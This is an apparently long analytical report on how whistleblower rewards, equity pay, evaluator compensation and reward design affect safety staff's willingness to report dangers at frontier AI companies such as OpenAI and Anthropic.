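CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* argues that moderate outside rewards strengthen internal reporting, because managers know that employees may report outside if their complaints are ignored, but that excessive rewards draw people away from it. In a later survey experiment, *Environmental governance and whistleblower rewards*, outside rewards discouraged internal reporting less among people who cared about others' welfare than among those who put themselves first. If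 safety staff are unusually public-spirited, such rewards should be less likely to make them skip internal reporting.

The American records don't show the feared shift away from internal reporting. Of the 1,666 employees whose court papers Dey and colleagues examined, 897 had reported internally before suing. That share did not fall measurably when expected rewards rose. The plausible range for the change was from a drop of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large shift is unlikely. About three-quarters of SEC award recipients had also tried to solve the problem inside their organisation.

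These figures cover only people who eventually went to the authorities. If a company's staff made 50 internal complaints a year before a reward existed and 40 afterwards, the ten missing complaints would appear in court records only if they became lawsuits. Few companies publish the internal data that would show whether rewards reduce internal reporting.

A programme's design also affects whether whistleblowers report internally or go outside the company first. The False Claims Act lets them go straight to court and gives them a reason to file quickly, because later copies of a suit earn nothing. The SEC encourages people to tell their employer first. If they then report to the SEC within 120 days, it treats their report as made on the day they told their employer.

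### What the law offers AI staff

Most of the laws and bills written for AI staff protect them from retaliation without offering them money.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report violations of the Act or company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore be protected without proving that anyone broke the law. But these provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who comes across the same danger may have to rely on more general laws.

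A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to breaches of that Act. Dey and colleagues point out that the directive doesn't require member states to offer rewards. In the United States, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. The bill would give AI workers nationwide a way to challenge retaliation.

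The main proposal to pay whistleblowers is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would give a share of the resulting fines to people who report illegal exports of the advanced chips used to train AI. Existing American reward programmes cover AI companies like any others, but only for fraud against the government or violations of securities law.

| Measure | Status | Protects staff who report? | Pays for reports? |
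|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Law | Yes | 15–30% of money recovered |
| SEC programme | Law | Yes | 10–30% of sanctions, if over $1 million |
| SB 53 | Law in California | Yes, mainly safety staff | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Law | Yes | Not required |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes | No |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Proposed | Yes | A share of fines for illegal exports |

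Developers have sometimes opposed even whistleblower protections that offer no payment. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### OpenAI's agreements and company policies

Company contracts can weaken legal rights, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. In July 2024, insiders complained to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. The complaint also alleged that they made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop anyone from talking to regulators. Earlier that year, it had also been criticised for making departing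 staff sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, a practice it has since dropped.

If the allegation about awards was accurate, the agreements removed the financial incentive even for staff who remained free to report. Many employees would not have known whether such a clause was enforceable, and they would have drawn attention to themselves by asking the company's lawyers. A reward programme therefore needs a rule that stops contracts from overriding it, and staff must know about the rule.

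OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy a few months later, a first among frontier AI companies according to Transformer. The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), covers contractors and interns as well as employees. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include failures to follow OpenAI's safety framework and gaps in pre-launch testing. Staff can report anonymously and go to regulators, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first.

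OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. If someone reports fraud, investigators gather evidence and decide whether anyone broke a rule. If someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and may refer it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The approach is reasonable when experts honestly disagree, but it may do little for a researcher who thinks the right people had all the facts and still made a reckless decision. The policy also treats disclosing confidential information to the media without permission as misconduct.

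The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised gaps in the earlier version of OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

Anthropic had published its own whistleblowing policy shortly before. AIWI highlights Anthropic's statement that it considers staff legally protected when they raise concerns internally about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, although the legal basis was unclear. Tying protection to the company's safety policy is useful because it extends protection to reports of broken promises that aren't illegal, but its value depends on what the policy promises. After Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause development with goals it grades itself, staff had fewer firm commitments to hold it to.

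Other developers have been less open. xAI said for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that it had a policy but had not made it public. After Anthropic published its policy, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies still had not published one. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

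Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's policy shows whether staff trust it. No representative survey of frontier lab staff about speaking up appears to have been published, and the available evidence is a small number of interviews. Some current and former employees told interviewers that they did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Another expected that using it would lead to subtle retaliation, the hardest kind to prove, rather than dismissal. People who distrust their employer may be more willing to be interviewed, so the interviews can't show how common these views are.

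### Dangers that produce no penalty

The existing programmes reward people for reporting violations of the law, but many of the dangers that safety staff worry about are legal, at least until they cause harm. The following hypothetical cases show that, in the United States, whether a report could earn an award depends little on how serious the danger is.

| What the employee reports | Possible legal violation | Possible award |
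|---|---|---|
| The company told investors it ran safety tests that it skipped | Securities fraud | Yes, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| The company lied about its tests to sell a model to a federal agency | False claim | Yes, a share of the money recovered |
| The company broke its published safety framework | SB 53 | No |
| The company followed its framework, but the tests missed a dangerous capability | Perhaps none | No |

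The last case may be the most dangerous, but it is the least likely to qualify for an award. Someone seeking an award would have a better chance looking for problems in the company's financial accounts than in its models.

Adding an award to SB 53 would have a limited effect because the law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A share of 10% to 30% would be at most $300,000 per violation, less than a year's base salary for many of the engineers concerned. If California also copied the SEC's requirement that penalties exceed $1 million, no single violation would qualify for an award.

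Awards might also discourage reports that earn nothing. If AI staff reacted the way the accounting students predicted whistleblowers would, a generous award for reporting securities fraud might make an unpaid warning about a model seem less worthwhile. The evidence for this is thin, but a regulator that introduced awards could check for it by tracking both paid and unpaid reports.

A legislature could pay awards from a public fund instead of from penalties, but the authorities would still have to judge whether a warning was valuable. In a fraud case, the penalty or settlement gives them a basis for doing so. A warning about a lawful but dangerous model leads to neither. If the company delays the launch and nothing happens, the warning may have prevented a disaster or caused a needless delay of several months, and the authorities would have to decide which before paying an award.

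## Equity pay: company data and events at AI labs

An employee may weigh a whistleblower reward against what she would lose by speaking up, which at a frontier AI lab can be millions of dollars in shares. A safety researcher with that much equity may become poorer if her findings delay a launch.

She then has a conflict of interest, which is different from crowding out. Suppose she would give up as much as $500,000 to get a danger dealt with, and a public warning would cost her $200,000 in lost salary. She would give the warning. If the company had given her shares that raised the cost to $1.2 million, she would keep quiet, though she would care just as much. If it replaced the shares with cash that she could keep, she would speak up. But if the shares had crowded out her motivation, so that she would give up only $100,000, she would stay silent even if the warning cost her just the original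 $200,000.

Equity could also distort her judgement. Someone who hopes a model is safe may find reassuring test results more convincing than worrying ones. Legal protection for whistleblowers does not correct this bias, because she sincerely believes there is nothing to report.

### Stock options, false accounts and product recalls

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company grants the option. It pays off only if the share price rises above that fixed price.

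Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, studied several hundred American companies accused of publishing false accounts. These companies granted ordinary employees more stock options during the misreporting than comparable companies did. The accused companies that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. Employees had a reason to keep quiet, since exposure would have reduced the value of their options.

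Other explanations are possible. False accounts push up the share price, which may make it easier for a company to be generous with options. The company may also be growing fast and have many new employees who know little about its accounts. Researchers can count only the allegations that become known, so the data would look much the same if options led people to complain to a manager instead of a regulator. The study supports the idea that equity discourages reporting, but it can't establish how many reports the options prevented, and it doesn't show whether the employees who stayed silent had stopped caring.

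Options may also affect the people who approve launches. Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, examined several hundred chief executives in industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options had more product safety problems, measured by recalls. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives.

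An option can encourage risk because its owner shares in the gains but can't lose more than the option is worth. In a hypothetical case, a company's shares trade at $100 and its chief executive has options to buy them at $100. A careful launch would raise the price to $105. A hasty one would be equally likely to move it to $130 or $70.

| Launch | Average share price | Average value of the option |
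|---|---|---|
| Careful | $105 | $5 |
| Hasty | $100 | $15 |

A shareholder does better with the careful launch, while the chief executive does better with the hasty one.

The recall data also have weaknesses. Innovative companies may rely more on options and also launch more untried products. Boards that want bold leadership may choose bold people and pay them in options, in which case the options didn't cause the boldness. Recalls also depend on a company's willingness to admit a fault, just as injury statistics depend on workers' willingness to report injuries, so many recalls can be a sign of caution.

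### How much AI staff have at stake

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). That was about six times the inflation-adjusted average at Google when it went public, the next-highest figure for a major technology start-up. OpenAI's total stock-based pay equalled 46.2% of its revenue.

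Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports, from the company's final prospectus, that employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares. Another 1.03 billion shares were in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares to people who stay long enough. Together they were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee, before tax and the cost of exercising the options.

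The average is a poor guide to what a typical researcher owns. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports estimates that put up to 2,800 employees above $10 million and 600 early ones above $100 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a different estimate of at least 400 above $100 million. These figures come from models of who owns what, because the prospectus gives only totals.

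The split between options and stock units matters more for whether employees stay silent. None of the stock units had vested by the first day of trading, and employees normally forfeit unvested units when they leave. At $83 a share, the stock units were worth about $85 billion, over a third of the total.

Anthropic's options also differ from the chief executive's in the example. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so at a share price of $83 each one is worth about $80. If the shares fall by 5%, each option loses a little over 5% of its value. Its owner has nearly as much to lose as a shareholder, so the recall study's argument about options and risk applies only weakly. It would apply better to someone who received options at the listing price.

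Even after shares vested, the company limited how soon its staff could sell them, according to Fore and to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Date | Employees | Co-founders |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026, the first day of trading | May sell up to 10% | Locked up |
| After the company's results for 2026 | Another 35% | Locked up |
| Mid-May 2027, or sooner after first-quarter results | The rest | A portion |
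| Mid-November 2027, or sooner after third-quarter results | | The rest |

An employee with $6 million in vested shares could therefore sell about $600,000 worth on the first day and another $2.1 million after the annual results, if the price stayed the same. The remaining $3.3 million would stay exposed to changes in the share price until spring. Securities law could also prevent an employee who discovered a serious undisclosed danger in that time from selling, because it generally forbids sales based on important nonpublic information.

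### What a warning could cost

A worked example helps to compare these stakes with a whistleblower reward. Suppose a researcher holds $6 million in equity, of which $3 million has not vested. She is thinking of going public about a danger. She expects the disclosure to reduce the share price by 5%, and sees a 30% chance that she will lose her job and with it her unvested shares. Her expected loss is

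    5% × $6 million + 30% × $3 million = $300,000 + $900,000 = $1.2 million

The exact figure is slightly lower, $1.155 million, because the shares she might forfeit would already have lost 5% of their value.

A reward of 30%, the top rate in the SEC's programme, would give her $300,000 from a $1 million penalty, the maximum per violation under SB 53. That would cover the fall in the price of her shares but leave her $900,000 short of her expected loss. To cover the whole loss, the penalty would have to be $4 million, even if she were certain to get the reward. With the 18.5% chance of a settlement that Dey and colleagues estimated for False Claims Act suits, it would have to be nearly $22 million.

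Her expected loss depends heavily on her circumstances.

| Situation | Loss from the share price | Expected loss of unvested shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public warning, as above | $300,000 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| Public warning, but legal protection cuts the chance of dismissal to 10% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Public warning, with all $6 million vested but unsold | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
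| Public warning, with everything vested and 45% already sold | $165,000 | $0 | $165,000 |
| Internal report that leaves the price unchanged, with a 10% chance of dismissal | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Three-quarters of the cost in the first row comes from unvested shares. In this example, protecting the researcher from dismissal or letting her shares vest sooner would therefore reduce the cost more than protecting her from market losses.

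The price effect is also small compared with ordinary share price movements. Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading. A fall of that size would have cost the researcher $510,000 even if she had disclosed nothing.

Her colleagues would lose money too. A 5% fall in Anthropic's share price at listing would have cut the value of employees' combined holdings by about $11.6 billion, or roughly $2.2 million each on average. This resembles the factory schemes in which one injury report costs the whole team its bonus, but the sums are far larger. A researcher who doesn't care about her own wealth may still hesitate to impose that loss on colleagues, particularly if she isn't sure she is right.

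### Refusals, resignations and signatures

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported for Vox that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose even their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. He said the equity he risked made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

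Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a very large financial threat doesn't silence everyone, but nobody has published how many people signed and then withheld criticism they would otherwise have made. There is a small hint in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that he and others published that June. Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed it gave their names, and none of the four current ones did. The current employees had unvested shares to lose, but they could also have lost their jobs, and the effects of these two risks can't be separated using the letter alone.

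Jacob Coxon gave up equity by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Mills reported. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. His resignation post warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It had over 115 million views by the time of the interview.

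Leaving before vesting made Coxon more credible, since nobody could accuse him of collecting his equity first. But his choice was not purely one of conscience over money, because he still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have given him some financial security. That equity also meant he would lose money if a warning hurt the whole industry, but might gain if it hurt only Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the pressure to do so in future.

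Mills contrasts Coxon with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. If people tend to wait for a vesting date before they leave, equity delays warnings but doesn't prevent them. A year's delay can matter a great deal when a new generation of models appears every few months.

Many employees have also spoken up without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Most presumably held equity, so equity doesn't stop people from calling for measures that could slow their own companies.

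Signing was much safer than resigning as Coxon did, however. A company can't easily punish hundreds of signatories, and they didn't accuse any particular employer. They also asked for action across the industry, which would not put one company behind its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's listing documents as taking a similar position, ruling out most pacing measures unless the whole industry adopts them. Employees who signed were therefore asking for something their employer might accept.

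The number is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 9,300 employees in 2026. If every signatory had worked at one of those two companies, about 12% of their staff would have signed, and the share across all AI companies must be lower. Some employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further and urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Anthropic's shares began trading six weeks later, so employees there who followed his advice at once would have forfeited unvested shares shortly before they had a market price. No one appears to have published a count of the people who left in response. A low count would be ambiguous anyway, since a researcher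 might stay for the money or because she thinks her replacement would be less careful.

If many did leave, the labs would lose the employees most willing to question a launch, which could weaken their safety culture. In making his appeal, Bengio is therefore partly betting that such people can achieve more outside the labs than inside them.

These stories overrepresent the worried staff who are least influenced by money. Suppose 100 researchers privately think a launch is dangerous. Ten would speak out whatever it cost them, 60 would only if it cost them less than $500,000, and 30 never would. If speaking out would cost each of them $1.2 million, only the first ten do it. Reporters who meet those ten might conclude that money has little influence on safety staff, even though 60 others stayed quiet because of it.

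Selection can also mislead in the opposite direction. A resignation by someone who gave up millions makes a better story than one by someone with nothing to lose, so the best-known cases probably exaggerate how often equity is the main obstacle. Many employees may also say nothing because they think their company is doing a good job.

### The case for giving safety staff shares

Supporters of equity argue that it ties employees' pay to the company's long-run value. A disaster could ruin an AI developer, so an employee whose shares vest over several years has a financial reason to prevent one in the third year. An annual cash bonus for shipping a model doesn't provide that incentive.

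The argument works for harms that the company would have to pay for, but it fails when most of the damage falls on other people. For example, a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion could launch a model now, with a 99% chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company and costs the public $50 trillion.

| Who | If it goes well (99%) | If it goes badly (1%) | Expected result |
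|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | +$100 billion | −$1 trillion | +$89 billion |
| An employee with $6 million in shares | +$600,000 | −$6 million | +$534,000 |
| The public | $0 | −$50 trillion | −$500 billion |

The shareholders and the employee both gain on average from a launch whose expected harm far exceeds its expected good. Longer vesting doesn't fix this, because the employee can never lose more than her shares. People's reasons for avoiding the worst outcomes that safety researchers discuss, such as human extinction, have nothing to do with the share price.

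A better argument is that wealth can make employees more independent. A researcher who has sold $5 million of shares can resign without worrying about rent, hire a lawyer or spend two years doing unpaid research. Equity that restrained her before it vested would then give her more freedom once she had sold it. On this view, Anthropic employees could become more outspoken after the company's listing, once the sale restrictions end. Palazzolo raises the broader question of departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

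The freedom that comes with vested wealth may not last if companies keep granting new shares, since each grant gives employees another reason to wait. People also get used to spending more. And someone who leaves because she can afford to is no longer there to challenge the next launch. Vested wealth would do more for safety culture if people used it to stay and argue, knowing they could afford to be fired. We can't tell from the events so far how many people do this.

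### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Adam Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash to address their conflict of interest. He pointed out that nearly everyone at AI companies, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, received much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so the people responsible for warning about risks could lose huge sums by doing so.

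The most interesting objection was that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. If an evaluator recommends stopping a launch and loses $300,000 as a result, her colleagues know that she means it. If she is paid only in cash, they may suspect that the recommendation was easy for her to make. Equity also marks her as an ordinary member of the company. Evaluators without it might look like a rival faction, and other employees might take their warnings less seriously.

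In reply, a defender of the proposal argued that a company shouldn't need such signals. An evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as she can, and the company should do what it already committed to do at that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal she seems or how much money she has lost, its risk management is broken. This resembles Kroll and colleagues' argument for agreeing in advance which concerns will be decisive.

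The critic accepted most of this but doubted that real companies work that way. It is also hard to specify in advance what should happen in every case. Even so, the critic thought that, under actual conditions, AI companies should pay risk evaluators in cash. The disagreement was therefore about the reform's drawbacks. Cash would make the evaluators' judgement more trustworthy but might make their colleagues less willing to act on it. Which effect is larger depends on whether a lab's main weakness is that evaluators fail to raise alarms or that managers ignore those alarms.

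Cost is a weaker objection to replacing equity with cash for risk evaluators, because they are only a small proportion of staff. One participant in the debate put the pay of mid-level engineers and researchers at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing equity with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year for 1,000 people, but less than $30 million for 50 evaluators. At OpenAI's 2025 average for stock pay, the cost for 50 evaluators would be $75 million. Companies would also keep the shares they would otherwise have granted.

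Deciding who counts as an evaluator is the harder practical problem. Senior managers may have more influence over a launch than the people who run the tests, and paying an evaluator in cash removes her own conflict of interest but not that of a manager who holds $50 million in shares. Some people wanted to take profit-linked equity away from all technical and policy staff, which would cost far more. A narrow definition is cheaper, but it makes moving between evaluation and other research awkward, because each move would change how people are paid.

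Participants also suggested paying evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then giving them a huge prize. That would exclude capable people who need a salary, and those who remained would probably have other income that created its own conflicts of interest. Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial to the world. It would remove the reward for merely profitable launches, but somebody would have to judge whether the condition had been met, possibly decades later.

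Paying evaluators in cash leaves some conflicts of interest in place. Their salaries still depend on the company's survival, and they may own shares from earlier years or from a previous employer. They would also see colleagues get rich while they did not. Committed researchers might accept this, but some of the most capable could move to teams that still paid in equity, leaving the lab with independent evaluators who were less able to find dangers.

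### Trustees, employee votes and donations at Anthropic

Anthropic has applied the principle behind Scholl's proposal at the top of the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of shares with no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so a trustee who supports a costly delay should not lose money by it.

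Disinterested trustees still need the knowledge and the will to intervene. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees elect their own successors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so shareholders can't simply vote in friendlier ones. The agreement governing the trust was not public when loops wrote, shortly before the listing.

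Employees other than the co-founders also receive Class E shares, which have no economic value but let them vote on certain limited matters. The employees who cast those votes also own the options and stock units described above. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trustees tried to slow the company down for safety reasons, the final decision could rest with people who had billions of dollars at stake. They might still side with the trustees, and Anthropic's culture interview, which includes a question about shares falling to zero, is meant to find people who would.

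Giving shares away is another possible way to reduce the conflict. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds to the equity they pledge. Canelakes reports that the company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer employees. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add about $53 billion at a share price of $95.

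Someone who has given away half her shares has half as much personal wealth tied to the next launch. But if she cares about the charities, the company's matching can increase her stake in the share price. Suppose the researcher with $6 million pledges $3 million and the company adds three shares for each of hers. Charities are then due to receive $12 million.

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge |
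|---|---|---|
| Her own equity | $6 million | $3 million |
| Charities' equity | $0 | $12 million |
| Her loss if the price falls 5% | $300,000 | $150,000 |
| Charities' loss if the price falls 5% | $0 | $600,000 |

A selfish employee now has less reason to keep quiet, but one who values a dollar for malaria nets as much as a dollar of her own has two and a half times as much, because a 5% fall would cost her and the causes she cares about $750,000 in total. She can also tell herself that she is keeping quiet to protect the malaria nets, which is easier to live with than doing it to protect a house. The most public-spirited staff, on whom a safety culture relies, could therefore face the largest conflict.

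The pledged shares would lose this influence once the charities had sold them. That will take time. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, but Canelakes found that the listing documents describe these pledges as voluntary and revocable. Until the founders give the shares away, they keep the financial interest and the power to decide which causes will benefit from a higher price.

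## Incentive designs for safety staff and how to test them

An AI lab that stops paying its evaluators in shares has to decide what to offer instead. It could pay only a salary or add bonuses, awards, research time or computing power, and it could announce these extras in advance or give them as a surprise. Researchers have tested most of these choices in shops, schools, hair salons and offices.

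### Fixed pay or a bonus

The clearest evidence that paying people extra to do their duty can backfire comes from a German supermarket chain. Alfitian, Sliwka and Vogelsang (2023), in *When Bonuses Backfire*, randomly assigned 346 apprentices to three groups for a year. One group could earn cash for months without an absence, another could earn extra vacation days, and the third got nothing extra. The cash bonus increased absence by about 50%, or more than five days a year per apprentice. The results for vacation days were inconclusive.

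In a survey afterwards, apprentices from the cash group felt less guilty about staying at home when they weren't sick. The newest apprentices accounted for the increase in absence, which stayed high after the bonus ended. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, since newcomers have the most to learn from what an employer pays for. A bonus for running required safety tests could similarly lead new staff to think that people often skip them.

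The attendance scheme for teachers in rural India did reduce absence, but the teachers had previously missed about 35% of their working days. Alfitian and colleagues suggest that absence was already so acceptable there that a bonus couldn't make it more acceptable. Contingent pay therefore looks safer for tasks people neglect than for those they already do out of duty.

Bonuses can also improve difficult work. *The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks* (Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues, 2024) reports field experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which bonuses helped teams perform better on an analytical problem even when the teams were already strongly motivated. This is good evidence against a general rule that bonuses spoil interesting work. The main objection to applying this result to AI safety is that a lab often can't tell whether a safety team has succeeded.

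Bonuses that staff can't influence are harder to defend. In *Why Bonuses Promote Deviant Behaviors*, Gagné, Jauvin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,024 developers at a video game company whose bonuses depended on the games' profits. The size of a developer's last bonus was unrelated to current motivation. Developers who were more certain of their next bonus reported more intrinsic motivation, but this may only mean that people enjoy working on successful games. A launch bonus at an AI lab has the same weakness, because one employee has little control over a model's sales.

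### Announced awards and surprises

Surprise rewards did little harm in the laboratory but backfired in a large experiment in Californian schools. *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, by Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, studied 15,329 students who had at least one month of perfect attendance in the autumn. In late January, some students received an unexpected certificate for that month, others received a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February, and the rest received nothing.

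Students with the surprise certificate missed 8.3% more school in February than those who heard nothing. The advance offer made no difference in February, but students who had received it missed 8.9% more school in March, after the offer had ended. In a follow-up experiment, there were signs that awards made perfect attendance seem neither normal nor expected. People who imagined getting the surprise award also tended to think they had already done more than the school required.

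The increase in February was only 0.06 days per student, and the researchers had not planned the March analysis. Still, a manager who gives a researcher a certificate for reporting a flaw might suggest to her that most colleagues would have kept quiet. It would be safer to thank her for what she found and say that the company expects such reports from everyone.

Surprise recognition worked better in an office. For *Employee Recognition and Performance* (2014), Bradler, Dur and colleagues hired 363 people for three hours of data entry at a flat wage, mostly in groups of eight. After two hours, they surprised some groups with thank-you cards. Performance rose by 5.2% when everyone in a group got a card and by 7.3% when only the best three did. Most of the 7.3% increase came from the people without a card, who improved by more than 10%. They had learned that they were behind and probably wanted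 to catch up.

Announcing an award can also raise performance. In *Getting More Work for Nothing?*, Kosfeld and Neckermann (2011) promised a congratulatory card to the student who did best on a database project, and performance rose by about 12%. These experiments are good evidence that recognition can increase simple, measurable work, but they don't show that it improves judgement. A researcher who sees colleagues praised for filing many reports may just file more herself.

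### Recognition, research time and computing power

The best-known comparison of recognition with money took place in Lusaka, Zambia, where a health organisation trained hairdressers and barbers to sell female condoms and advise customers on preventing HIV. In *No margin, no mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) randomly assigned 205 areas of the city to four schemes. Sellers received no reward, 10% of the price, 90% of the price, or a star for each sale, displayed on a chart in the salon.

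The researchers estimated that all the sellers together would have sold 10,686 condoms without a reward, 11,938 with the small payment, 12,504 with the large one and 22,496 with stars. The advantage of stars lasted all year, so novelty can't explain it. To check whether the charts themselves attracted customers, the researchers gave some of the other salons similar charts showing average sales in the area. Those charts had no effect.

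During training, the sellers could keep a small sum of money or give it to an HIV charity. Those who gave more went on to respond more strongly to both stars and money. If rewards mainly crowded out commitment to the cause, one would expect them to respond less strongly.

The payments may have had little effect because they were small. The larger one was about 450 kwacha per pack, while the average salon earned over 330,000 kwacha a week. Payments did increase sales among the poorest sellers. An engineer earning $320,000 a year is more like the better-off sellers, since a $500 bonus is less than half a day's pay.

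Recognition might not work as well for people who already find their jobs meaningful. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed and found that recognition helped less when the job seemed more meaningful, while money helped equally either way. Safety researchers might therefore gain less from recognition than product engineers. The Zambian study suggests the opposite, perhaps because it compares people with different levels of commitment rather than jobs with different levels of meaning.

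Awards can have the same problems as bonuses. *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) found that an attendance award at an industrial laundry helped employees who had often been late, but that staff gamed its rules and other employees became less motivated. *Awards at work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2014) found that call centre employees who won an award for voluntary work then did better at their main job, but only briefly. An earlier version of the study, *Awards at Work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2012), found that a first award had a larger effect than later ones.

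Praise may at least be safer to stop than cash. In a factory experiment reported in *It's (Not) All About the Jacksons*, cash, a family meal voucher and praise each raised output by over 5%. Output fell after the cash bonus ended but not after the praise ended. The fall was smaller among employees who had chosen cash themselves, which is a reason to let people choose their reward.

There appear to be no published experiments on rewarding safety staff with computing power or research time. The argument for these rewards is that they help recipients do their work and are most valuable to people who want to do more research, so they should attract fewer applicants who only want money. The main objection is that a lab shouldn't make important safety research wait until somebody wins a prize. It should fund that research first and use extra computing power as a reward only for projects that staff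 choose themselves.

### How managers present a reward

Two experiments tested whether the wording of an offer matters. In *Applying self-determination theory to understand the motivational impact of cash rewards* (Thibault Landry, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), researchers offered 123 students a $10 gift card for solving word puzzles. They told some students the card was a token of appreciation for their contribution, and others that it was a way to reinforce performance standards.

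Students who read the appreciative version reported more intrinsic motivation, averaging 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.6 for the others. They also solved more puzzles. In a second experiment, with 325 adults online and a $25 card, the motivation averages were closer, at 4.7 and 4.4. Neither experiment had a group that read a neutral description, so it isn't clear whether appreciation helped or pressure hurt. The tasks were also brief and didn't affect anyone's career.

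Evidence from real jobs is less clear. In a doctoral thesis, Hewett used daily diaries to study everyday rewards at work. When people were thinking about a reward during a task, they felt more external pressure to do it, but their own reasons for doing it did not weaken.

How a company pays a bonus can also matter. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) tested paying bonuses in advance at 294 car dealerships and taking them back if staff missed their targets. The results were imprecise but suggested substantial harm. A lab should therefore be wary of paying a safety bonus in advance and reclaiming it after an incident. The threat of losing the money would also give staff a reason to hide incidents.

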